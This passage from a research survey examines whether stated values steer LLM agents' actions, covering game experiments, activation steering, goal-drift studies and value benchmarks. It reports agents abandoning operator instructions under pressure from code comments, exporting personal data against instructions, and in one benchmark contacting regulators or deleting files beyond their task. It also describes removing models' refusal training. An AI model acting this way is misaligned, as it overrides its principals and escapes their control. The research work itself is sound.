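| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 0.51 | 789 | 413 | 16.3% |
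| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.46 | 497 | 695 | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.43 | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.18 | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

The alignment rates are low partly because the formula ignores every case in which the model agreed both times. Those cases are the majority, since the models agreed with roughly 70% to 80% of what they saw. Across all cases, the two answers conflicted only 14% to 19% of the time. If a model agreed 80% of the time in each task and its answers were independent, 32% would conflict. GPT-4o-mini's answers would score about 0.9 instead of 0.56 if the formula tracked agreement rather than disagreement. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

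The direction of the mismatches also differs between models. In nearly all of GPT-3.5-turbo's mismatches, the model rejected a value and then picked the action that expresses it. In four-fifths of Claude Sonnet 4's, the model endorsed a value and then didn't pick the action that expresses it.

GPT-4o-mini was most consistent when it spoke as an American (0.67) and least consistent as a Filipino (0.47), and Llama 3.3 ranged from 0.52 for France to 0.30 for Uganda. Several models did worse on African and Asian countries, though the DeepSeek model scored almost as well on Egypt (0.58) as on the United States (0.59). Scores varied about as much by topic, with Llama 3.3 scoring 0.55 on health and 0.32 on religion. For GPT-4o-mini, most values had small gaps, but "independent", "moderate" and "choosing own goals" had large ones in many countries. The gap for "choosing own goals" was the widest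 of all 56 values in the Philippines but small in the United States.

ValueActionLens compares a model's stated inclinations with its choices. Its prompts assign a country but never a value, so it does not measure prompt steerability. The "actions" are sentences on a multiple-choice list, and newer models have replaced all seven models tested. Still, the results suggest that asking a model what it values is an imperfect way to predict even its multiple-choice answers.

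### Assigned traits that change choices

Experiments with games come closer to testing steering, because researchers can assign the model a trait in the prompt and score what it then does. Most of these experiments assign personality traits instead of values. A trait describes how someone tends to behave, but a prompt that calls the player selfish or cooperative works much like a value statement.

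Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The models played 100 ten-round games against each of five simple programs, such as one that always defects and one that copies the model's previous move.

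Before the games, each model completed a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. The three models rated themselves 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 out of 5 on agreeableness, which covers warmth and willingness to cooperate, but they played differently. GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated relatively often with the program that always defects, while GPT-5 frequently defected in the last round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. When the researchers put GPT-5's own scores into its prompt, its cooperation with the friendlier programs rose to nearly 100%.

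The researchers then set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the others at their measured values. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. This is a large effect on action, and it can lose the models many points, even though the prompt also told them to collect as many as they could. Against the program that copies its opponent's previous move, constant defection earns 14 points over ten rounds and constant cooperation earns 30. Constant defection does beat that program by 14 to 9, though, which may be what a competitive player wants.

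The four traits other than agreeableness had little effect, apart from a weak effect of extraversion in GPT-3.5-turbo. This is probably because of the prompt's wording. It describes an agreeableness of 5 as "highly cooperative and trusting", which matches the game's "Cooperate" move. It describes openness as a taste for new experiences, which doesn't obviously favor either move in a prisoner's dilemma.

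Traits such as extraversion can affect what agents do when the game includes actions that express them. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash could move around as well as cooperate or defect, and those with higher assigned extraversion moved farther (a correlation of 0.58). But the neurotic agents switched strategies slightly less than others and kept their distance, whereas neurotic people in a comparable experiment switched often.

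An instruction can even have the opposite of its intended effect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared a cooperative persona with a selfish one in five models while varying the size of the payoffs. Qwen and Grok cooperated substantially more under the selfish persona at every payoff size. Gemini, Claude and GPT also cooperated more under the selfish persona when all the payoffs were fractions. When the payoffs included numbers above one, Gemini and Claude behaved as instructed, and the persona made no difference for GPT. The data do not show why the personas had these effects.

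### Assigned traits that change only the explanation

The clearest case of a stated value changing what a model says but not what it does comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models play both roles with €40 at stake. The proposer could offer an even split or keep €32 and offer €8. The responder always faced the €8 offer.

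The prompt gave each player one of five levels of selfishness. At level 1 the player rarely harms others and puts fairness before personal gain, while at level 5 the player ruthlessly pursues their own interests. Each model played each role 1,000 times at every level, at two settings of randomness.

| Selfishness level | Proposers who offered an even split | Responders who accepted €8 |
|---|---|---|
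| 1 | 91% | 69% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 5 | 17% | 75% |

The proposers followed the prompt, and their choices changed more sharply than people's do. Across the same range of measured selfishness, even splits among human proposers fell from 90% to 34%. The responders' choices rose and then fell, ending close to where they began, but their explanations kept changing. The share of written justifications that mentioned fairness dropped from 89% at level 1 to 9% at level 5, declining steadily in both roles.

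The average for responders was flat, but some models reacted strongly to the prompt, in different directions. Five of the 17 models accepted every offer at every level, so the prompt did not change their choices at all. The assigned level alone explained 4% of the variation in responders' choices, while differences in how each model reacted to the level explained 26%. In a small follow-up with the newer GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, behaviour was even more all-or-nothing.

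Ferraz and colleagues also tried a stronger prompt in five of the models. It spelled out what each level of selfishness implied for the payoffs in that role. The correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to 0.46, so the responders could act on the assigned trait once the prompt connected it to the decision.

### Personas, reframing and internal steering

If a prompt mostly changes a model's explanation, methods that change the task or the model's internal state should affect its choices more. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compared these approaches in the dictator game. One player offers the other a share of a pot of money and keeps the entire pot if the other refuses, so any offer above zero is a gift. Most of the ten open-weight models examined tended to offer close to half.

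The persona test put descriptions of 60 fictional people from a public dataset into the prompt, such as Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary who combines tradition with curiosity. The choice of persona explained about 65% of the variation in offers from Google's Gemma 3, but only 1% to 6% in the six other models tested. In the role of an accountant named Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% of the pot and defended this as a practical balance that suited her professional values. The persona changed how the model explained its offer, but the model tended to offer a near-even split anyway.

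Rewriting the game as a currency trade had a much larger effect. In this version, a trader can offer a discount to an institutional buyer and gets the full market price if the buyer refuses. Giving nothing away is again the most profitable choice, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. The model's role also mattered. Mistral Small 3.2 advised a player to offer about 6% of the pot, but offered about 51% when a similar prompt told it to be that player.

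The researchers also tried activation steering with what they call a control vector, a direction built from pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". Adding the vector pushed offers towards zero, and reversing it pushed them towards half. Gemma 3 offered nothing in the basic game, but it shared when steered strongly enough towards fairness.

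Cook and colleagues conclude that personas have less effect than reframing or control vectors. The comparison is unfair to prompting in two ways. A job, an age and a home town don't specify how generous a model should be, so the personas were poor value statements. The 1% to 6% also measures only how far the personas differed from one another. If all 60 had raised a model's offers by the same amount, the figure would have been zero. The sentences used to build the control vector do state values, so a fair test would compare the vector with those sentences used as prompts. Reframing has a different problem as a method of steering. It keeps the arithmetic the same but changes the moral question, since few people would call a trader selfish for refusing a bank a discount.

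Internal steering can also leave words and actions out of step. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, worked with one small model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They prompted it to answer 50 moral dilemmas altruistically and then selfishly, and took the average difference $x$ between its internal states at one layer. During a game they changed the state $a$ at that layer to

$$\tilde a=a+\beta x$$

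where $\beta$ sets the strength and direction of the push. In a dictator game with $100, the average gift rose from $15 with no steering to as much as $55 at $\beta=3$. In a game where the model had earlier cost another player $100 and could now pay compensation, steering from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating of its answers but raised the payment by only half.

Sun and Zhang built a second direction for forgiveness and tested it in a trust game, where one player sends money that triples on the way and the other decides how much to return. The model played with a partner who had betrayed it before. As the steering towards forgiveness grew stronger, a judge model rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but the model sent its partner less money. It wrote about carefully rebuilding confidence and sent around $30.

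These results concern activation steering, so they can't show what a value statement would do. They do show that a text rating can be a misleading measure of a strategy. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also selected the answers that the researchers used to build each direction, so it may favour the style of talk that steering produces. The compensation result is also weaker than it looks. It uses a push of 5, but the researchers mostly kept to 3 or less because the model's answers became less coherent above that. Payments were also capped, so one that started above a third of the maximum could not triple.

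### Predicting how a character will play

Another way to compare words with actions is to ask a model how a character will behave and then have it play that character. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) did this with three open-weight models in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, using the trust game. They gave the models 50 fictional people with randomly assigned personality traits and details such as age, education and politics. Each model ranked the groups within an attribute, such as age groups, by how trusting it expected them to be. It then played each person and decided how much of $10 to send.

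The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the predicted order and the actual one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. These are the medians over nine attributes:

| What the model predicted | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, without seeing the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust, after reading the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
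| Dollars sent, after reading the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The models always predicted the right order for openness, but their order for education was at least slightly backwards in every model with every question. Reading the rules lowered the match in two of the three models. When asked for dollar amounts, the models misjudged the share of variation that openness explained by more than 50 percentage points.

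In the part of the study closest to steering, the researchers gave the model a belief to act on, such as that older people are more generous. The model's actions sometimes matched the belief better when it came from the model's own earlier predictions, but tended to match worse when the researchers imposed a belief that contradicted its original one. A value stated in a prompt resembles an imposed belief when the model would not have assumed it by itself.

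Some of the mismatch may be noise. With 50 people, some groups are small, and an attribute with two levels, such as citizenship, can only score 1 or −1. The models are also from 2024.

### Three explanations for the gap

An agent that talks about a value but doesn't act on it may have failed to use information it has. It may also have faced a choice that the value doesn't settle, or the researchers may have mismeasured its words or actions. All three explanations have some support, and each calls for a different remedy.

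Mannekote and colleagues favour the explanation that models fail to use what they know, since their models seemed to hold plausible beliefs about people but did not apply them consistently. This explanation also fits GPT-5, which described itself as agreeable on the questionnaire but cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma once its prompt repeated that description. Ferraz and colleagues similarly think their responders process the assigned personality but fall back on defaults from training when the payoffs are explicit.

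But a responder's choice is a poor test of selfishness, because the trait doesn't clearly favour either option. A selfish player has good reason to accept €8, since it is better than nothing. A vindictive player might reject it to hurt the proposer, and a fair-minded one might reject it on principle or accept it to keep the peace. In describing the human evidence, Ferraz and colleagues say in one passage that selfish people accept unfair offers more often and in another that they accept them less often. A prompt that changes only a responder's reasons may have worked perfectly, because opposite characters can reasonably make the same choice for different reasons.

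The same problem affects ValueActionLens. One model endorsed loyalty in the context of religion in the United States, then picked an action in which a person publicly criticises fellow members of their religious group over disagreements. Shen and colleagues count this as a gap between value and action, but the alternative was unwavering support every time, which many loyal people would not give. Another model rejected social power at work in India, which the test defines as control and dominance over others, but chose to delegate tasks and hold a team to its deadlines. Most managers do that whether or not they enjoy dominating people. The forgiveness result is doubtful for the same reason, because sending $30 to someone who has already cheated you is arguably giving them a second chance.

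Measurement problems are the easiest to demonstrate, because the same answers from GPT-4o-mini can score 0.56 or about 0.9 depending on how they are scored. The games themselves may also be a poor test of action. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites an experiment in which people's personalities predicted their choices in a prisoner's dilemma only when the payoffs were real. A language model never receives the money, so its move in a game may be closer to a questionnaire answer than to an action with consequences.

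The three explanations predict different results, so an experiment could separate them. Researchers could first ask a group of people which choice fits the stated value in each task, and keep only the tasks on which nearly everyone agrees. If the gap disappears, the original tasks were too open-ended. If it remains, researchers could ask the model the same question in a separate conversation. If the model names the right choice there but makes the wrong one in the game, it can work out what the value requires but doesn't act on it. If it names the wrong choice, it can't work out what the value requires.

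Ruling out faulty measurement would require scoring words and actions on the same scale, such as by comparing the gift a model announces with the gift it makes, and checking that the gap remains when the judge or formula changes. *M3-BENCH* (2026) does part of this by separately scoring what an agent does, how it reasons and what it tells other players. For example, its criteria for openness include switching strategies when incentives change, considering alternatives in the reasoning, and making unusual proposals to others.

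Of the experiments here, the stronger prompts in the ultimatum game come closest to this kind of test, but they omit the separate question about which choice fits the value. When the prompt linked selfishness to the payoffs, the responders' choices began to follow it, though their acceptance rates moved further from human rates. Either the models already knew what selfishness implied and needed a reminder, or the word "selfish" was ambiguous and the prompt specified its meaning.

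## The view that the model's trained priorities set the limit

Ferraz and colleagues suspected that their responders fell back on defaults from training, whatever level of selfishness the prompt assigned. If such defaults roughly rank the model's priorities, with security above convenience, for example, a value statement would work when it agrees with that ranking. A statement that asks the model to favour a lower priority would fail, or work at first and wear off during a long task.

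Developers train some priorities into models deliberately. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant as "invariants". The company trained the model to keep that identity by using questions designed to talk it into being something else. Other priorities may be side effects of training. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes an "assistant prior" that pulls models back towards articulate, knowledgeable answers when a prompt asks them to play a six-year-old or a struggling student.

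We can test this view by telling one agent to put convenience before security and another to put security before convenience, then giving each arguments for the opposite. If trained priorities matter, one agent should give way more than the other.

### Coding agents under pressure

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, ran this test with OpenCode, an open-source harness that lets a model read and edit files. The agents worked on three small codebases: an analytics platform, a login system and a payment service. A file of standing instructions, which OpenCode adds to the system prompt, told the agent what to do:

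| Value pair | Instruction favouring the first value | Instruction favouring the second value |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and privacy | Send full user records to the data pipeline | Anonymise every record |
| Convenience and security | Write test-account passwords into the code | Keep passwords out of the code |
| Efficiency and security | Rely on the login check already made | Check the login again before each sensitive operation |

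In each run, the agent received 12 coding requests in random order. Each pair of values had four conditions, and in two of them the code contained comments arguing against the instruction. These comments ranged in force from a colleague's suggestion to a regulator's inquiry. Each of three models went through every condition ten times, for a total of 360 runs.

A program searched the new code for text that showed, for example, whether the anonymising setting was on. If the agent refused a request, that step didn't count. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, separately judged whether each violation was deliberate.

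| Model | Utility and privacy | Convenience and security | Efficiency and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Drifted to privacy | Drifted to security | Drifted to security |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Drifted to privacy | Drifted to security | Little drift |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Drifted to utility | No clear deliberate drift | Little drift, except in one run |

GPT-5 mini shows the asymmetry best. When instructed to send full records, it complied at every step if the code contained no counterarguments, but violated the instruction almost every time if the code contained them. It almost never strayed from the instruction to anonymise, even under pressure. In the efficiency runs with pressure, it followed the instruction at first but violated it 100% of the time by the ninth request. Gemini 3 Flash classified these violations as deliberate.

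GPT-5 mini drifted towards the safety-related value in all three pairs, Haiku in two and Grok in none. Grok's only confirmed pattern went the other way, as it exported personal data after an instruction to anonymise it and reported the export to the user. Saebo and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they call it consistent across all three models and value pairs.

The researchers suggest that Grok had weaker safety training. That may be true, but it makes the view hard to refute. If we infer a model's priorities from its drift, we can't use them to explain that drift, so we need to measure them separately. *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, an Alignment Forum post, tried this by ranking models' values from their answers to chat questions that pit one value against another. The rankings sometimes predicted behaviour in settings unrelated to safety, but not consistently.

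### What contributed to the drift

Saebo and colleagues identify three contributing factors: the value itself, pressure from the comments, and accumulated context, meaning everything the agent has read and written so far in the run. Instructions that opposed security or privacy failed more often than instructions that supported them. The comments substantially increased violations in the experiments where any occurred. Violations also tended to increase from one request to the next, especially under pressure.

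The effects of context and pressure are hard to separate here. By the ninth request, an agent in the pressure condition has seen more counterarguments and, if it has started to drift, several examples of its own violations. The study didn't vary these factors independently, and the researchers say their causal analysis is limited.

The runs without pressure are a problem for a simple version of this view. When the code contained no arguments against an instruction, Haiku rarely broke it, even if the instruction was to write passwords into the source code. Its priorities therefore did not stop the prompt from working, but they seem to have affected which arguments could later change its behaviour.

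The asymmetry may also be partly due to stronger arguments on one side. A warning that regulators are investigating a leak of personal data is more alarming than a complaint about lost accuracy, and many human programmers would stop and ask about it. Researchers could test this explanation by having people rate how persuasive the comments are and using only pairs with equal ratings.

Models can also stop following some instructions when nobody argues against them. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested Mistral Large 3 in a routine debugging session where it had to include an incident number and avoid bullet points. At the thirteenth turn, every response included the number, but 63% also had bullet points. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, avoided bullet points throughout. Avoiding bullet points has little to do with values, so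 a model can stop obeying a prohibition without any conflict of values.

This offers another explanation for GPT-5 mini's drift in the efficiency runs, where the instruction prohibited repeating the login check. It doesn't explain the password runs, where the convenience instruction required the agent to add a password and the security instruction prohibited it, yet the agents drifted towards security. The password runs are therefore better evidence that the value matters. However, the program counted a missing password as a violation, so an agent that forgot to add one looked as though it was protecting security. Forgetting may be why violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok rose even without pressure, since the judge did not find those violations deliberate.

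These instructions were also much more specific than a value statement. They were 100 to 300 lines long and gave examples for each part of the codebase, so in this report's terms they are closer to preferences than values. The study included no runs without an instruction, so it can't show how much the instructions changed the agents' behaviour.

### Earlier work on goal drift

Research on goal drift began with a simpler conflict. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. No stock served both goals. The agents then received news articles and emails that pushed them towards the other goal without directly telling them to switch.

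Let $\phi_b$ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal when there is no pressure, and $\phi_e$ the share when there is. Goal drift is

$$GD=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e)$$

An agent that invests 80% in line with its goal without pressure and 60% with it has a drift of 0.2.

The four models came from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families. Over 30 simulated quarters with a plain prompt, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. We would expect this difference if training had taught the models to care more about harm to the environment than about a fund's returns. However, the models drifted under both goals, and Arike and colleagues note that the difference may come from the messages, which a language model wrote.

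They also found that the messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers commonly train for. One email argued for profit by saying that pension funds needed the money. An appeal to the same trained value can therefore push an agent towards either goal, which makes drift harder to predict from a list of priorities.

A stronger prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other completely, reduced drift significantly in every case. It was less effective when the agent had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, some with temporary phases of 64 quarters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks, though it sometimes failed to sell the ones it already owned.

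Arike and colleagues then changed parts of the agents' history to find out why they drifted. They first replaced the temporary phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Drift fell sharply for nearly all the models, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. Next, they replaced the agents' earlier actions with nonsense sentences. As the nonsense accumulated, the agents increasingly failed to act on their goal, and the models that did worst were generally those that had drifted most in the original test. This suggests that drift comes from pattern-matching, a tendency to continue whatever the context contains. Most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

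### Drift that newer models inherit

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models and a more explicit prompt. The models were told to maximise profit and pressed to reduce emissions. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 quarters, but GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 recovered. In a harder test with a temporary goal that lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of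 the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

Trained priorities don't explain this well, because the same models had resisted the same pressure when they started from a clean record. In a more direct test of the two explanations, Menon and colleagues let the models maximise profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. If training had made emissions the higher priority, the new instruction should have been easy to follow, but the models' past actions outweighed it.

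The researchers also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent was instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from the administration argued for treating the sickest patients first, and critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Medical need should rank above insurance in almost any priorities a developer would want to train. Yet most of the newer models followed the instruction with little drift. The exceptions were the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each experiment had only five runs, but the results count somewhat against the claim that trained priorities set a firm limit.

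GPT-5 mini did well in these tests and badly in the coding experiment. It may prioritize login security over emissions. It may also be more likely to accept a comment in a company's code than an email from an angry investor, since the comment could be a legitimate update to its instructions.

Models differ in whose instructions they follow. When Menon and colleagues put profit in the system prompt and low emissions in a user message, both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. How strongly a model favored the system prompt predicted drift poorly. Qwen3-235B favored it more than any model except the two GPT-5 models, but drifted easily elsewhere.

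### Resistance without pressure

So far, the conflict has come from arguments or from the agent's own history. If trained priorities set a limit by themselves, that limit should also appear in a single choice with no outside pressure. Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested this in *RobotValues*. They gave 8,707 generated pictures of homes to ten small models that take both images and text, and asked each model to choose a household robot's next action from a list. In one picture, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching and crying. The robot could clean the floor, which favours safety, or comfort her.

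When first left to choose freely, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. The prompt then named a value to prioritise. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% when that value matched the action the model had already chosen, but from 13% to 25% when it conflicted, compared with about 20% for picking at random.

A model that ignored the prompt and repeated its first choice would score near 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. The prompt, or the shuffled order of the options, therefore changed some choices, but rarely to the requested value. Models' failure to understand the options explains only part of this. Even when a model could correctly identify which value an action served, it chose the right action in only 16% to 29% of the conflicting cases.

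*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* found nearly the opposite, with an explicit instruction raising the targeted value to first place all 20 times. Its scenarios also contained conflicts, so conflict alone can't explain why a prompt fails. The models may explain the difference, since the robot study used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and this one used GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. The tasks also differed, and writing advice that favours privacy is easier than finding the one action on a list that protects it.

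Privacy's low rank in the robot study also doesn't match the coding experiment, where GPT-5 mini and Haiku abandoned an instruction in order to protect privacy. Priorities may vary by model and kind of task rather than hold for language models in general.

Selfish values meet resistance in text too. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 fictional characters and used another model to mark inconsistencies with each character's traits. Average scores were 3.21 for moral heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop came with selfishness, and outright malice added little to it. The score for each character was

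$$S=5-0.5D-0.1D_m+0.15T$$

where $D$ is the total penalty for inconsistencies, $D_m$ is the largest single penalty and $T$ is the number of dialogue turns. Since a minor inconsistency adds 1 to $D$, the drop of 0.43 between flawed and selfish characters amounts to less than one more minor slip per character.

Yi and colleagues attribute the limit to safety training, because the models had the most trouble with traits such as deceitfulness and manipulation. *PERSONA* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using activation steering. Steering a model towards self-interest raised its self-interest score from 7.7 to only 12.6 out of 100, while steering it towards carelessness raised its carelessness score by 81 points. Developers don't want careless models either, but their training may not target carelessness directly.

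But a model's resistance to a trait in writing doesn't always carry over to its choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated once the prompt gave them the lowest agreeableness score, so a model can apparently play like an egoist even if it writes one unconvincingly.

In ordinary conversations, open resistance is rare. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2025, leaving out those that were mainly factual. Claude supported the user's values in about 43% and resisted them in 5.4%. In another 6.6%, it reframed the user's values, acknowledging the concern but suggesting a different perspective. This often happened when people asked about mental health or relationships.

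Claude also repeated the user's own value in 20.1% of supportive exchanges, but in only 1.2% of exchanges where it strongly resisted. Strong resistance was most common when users expressed values such as rule-breaking or moral nihilism, often while trying to get harmful content. Users who appeal to tradition or frugality will seldom meet such resistance. These results cover written replies, though, and Claude models did the classifying.

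### Removing safety training

A more direct test is to weaken a model's safety training and see whether it follows instructions better. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) asked agents to summarise a company's confidential documents and write internal logs. Half of the 128 scenarios contained evidence of wrongdoing, such as hidden accounting fraud. The agents also had tools for sending emails, exporting documents and changing or deleting files, none of which the task required.

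The researchers compared four open models with "abliterated" versions, in which someone has removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests. These are the results for the scenarios with wrongdoing:

| Model | Contacted outsiders: original | Contacted outsiders: abliterated | Any violation: original | Any violation: abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.4% | 6.9% | 57.8% | 30.9% |
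| Mistral Small 24B | 27.5% | 0.3% | 84.1% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 18.4% | 61.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen Coder 32B | 7.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 64.1% |

Gemma and Mistral almost stopped reporting the company to regulators, journalists or the police, which suggests that safety training had caused much of that behaviour. Llama did not change in this way, and both Llama and Qwen broke their instructions more often overall. Many of the violations involved altering or deleting files, which would not obviously protect the public. Keluskar and colleagues report some conflicting figures in their text and tables, so only the large changes deserve much weight.

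GPT-5 mini exceeded its instructions in 0.3% of runs in the same benchmark. This is another sign that trained concern for safety does not necessarily override a prompt, even in a model that drifts easily when someone argues with it.

### Retraining as a remedy

If trained priorities limit what a prompt can do, one remedy is to retrain the model. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with GPT-4o, which tended to cooperate too much and respond too little to incentives. They trained one version to be purely self-interested and another to weigh its own interest against the moral question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

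Their training examples came from economic games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move. The payoffs satisfy

$$T>R>P>S$$

where the letters stand, in order, for the payoffs from defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating with a defector. A self-interested second player always defects, because $T>R$ and $P>S$. A self-interested first player who expects this also defects, to get $P$ instead of $S$. The moral player notices that everyone gets $R$ if all cooperate and only $P$ if all defect, which is a reason to cooperate. Lu and colleagues calculated the best strategy for each type and trained the models on the resulting choices and reasoning.

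The training affected decisions outside these games. Both versions said a self-driving car should save the greater number of people. The self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk, while the moral version gave the same answer whoever was inside. The original GPT-4o consistently favoured other people over itself.

In a simulated market with two sellers, the researchers used one prompt that implicitly encouraged high prices and another that emphasised competition. Under the first prompt, GPT-4o set prices close to a monopolist's, the self-interested version set lower ones, and the moral version set the lowest. Under the second, the self-interested version charged the standard competitive price and the moral version charged well below it. Changing the prompt affected GPT-4o's prices most and the moral version's least.

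So this training instilled a value but made the agents less responsive to the prompt. That suits a company that wants every agent to behave the same way, but it is less useful when the same agent has to act on Sarah's love of tradition and then on another user's frugality.

An alternative is to train a model to follow whichever value the prompt names. Han and colleagues did this with the smallest Qwen model in their robot study, and its accuracy on conflicting values rose from 18% to 78%. The skill transferred only modestly to other material, with accuracy rising from 48% to 53.5% on a test of picking written replies that match one of Schwartz's values. The robot scenarios also consist of single choices, so they don't show whether the trained model would keep to its assigned value through a dozen requests while editing files that contain arguments for another.

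## Which values move and which do not

Most people who deploy an agent can't retrain the model behind it, so they need to know which values a prompt can move. *VALUEFLOW*, by researchers at Seoul National University, compares 32 values in ten models. It scores short written answers rather than actions.

### Steering to a set strength

Each prompt describes a person who strongly values something (+2), slightly values it (+1), slightly rejects it (−1) or strongly rejects it (−2). In the prompts for benevolence, that something is the welfare of people one is often in contact with. The model then answers a question in up to 100 words, such as whether to give a large sum to charity or keep it for a luxury. There are 500 questions, 100 from each of five existing collections, which include opinion polls and moral dilemmas.

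Twelve of the values come from a version of Schwartz's theory that adds humility and face (concern for one's public image). The others are six moral foundations (such as fairness and loyalty), seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, and seven groups of human rights.

Simple ratings turned out to be unreliable. When several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value 48% of the time. Ranking the texts against each other reduced this to 29%, so the researchers score answers by rank. A judge model receives the answer along with five texts that already have scores, and orders all six from most supportive to most opposed. It does this three times with different texts. Let $s_1$ to $s_6$ be how strongly the texts in first to sixth place support the value. The researchers set the probability of that order at

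$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{5}\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\dots+e^{s_6}}$$

Each factor is the chance that the text in place $i$ beats all those below it. The researchers hold the five known strengths fixed and find which strength for the answer makes the judge's rankings most probable. They convert that strength to a score between −10 and 10, then subtract the score of the same model's unsteered answer to get the steering gain.

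Prompts hardly moved conformity in either direction. They raised hedonism and most of the human rights but were less effective at lowering them. Many of Schwartz's values and Ross's duties moved both ways, although security started so high that it mostly fell.

The paper shows most results for single values as charts, but it prints average scores for four values on a separate set of questions. It compares prompts that describe the value itself with prompts that describe two narrower or related values:

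| Value | Reject | Value | Reject, through two others | Value, through two others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | −3.3 | 6.5 | −3.7 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | 4.7 | 7.1 | −1.7 | 7.5 |
| Face | 5.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| Humility | 2.5 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

Different prompts moved the benevolence score across a range of 9.8 points, but the conformity score across only 2.4. When the prompt described someone who rejects conformity, the answers still supported it. The conformity score dropped to −1.7 when the prompt described someone who rejects both of its parts, obeying rules and avoiding upsetting others. A value can therefore seem fixed because of how the prompt describes it.

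The sizes of these shifts are hard to compare across values. Each value has its own scale, fitted to its own texts, and the researchers warn against treating the scores as a common measure. If the texts about conformity are more extreme than those about benevolence, the same size of change in an answer will produce a smaller shift in the conformity score. The directions of the shifts are therefore more reliable than a ranking of values by the size of their shifts.

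The shifts were about as large for questions that had little to do with the value as for questions closely related to it. This may not hold for agents, because they can only choose among the options they find.

### Differences between models

The ten models fell into three groups:

| Group | Models | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
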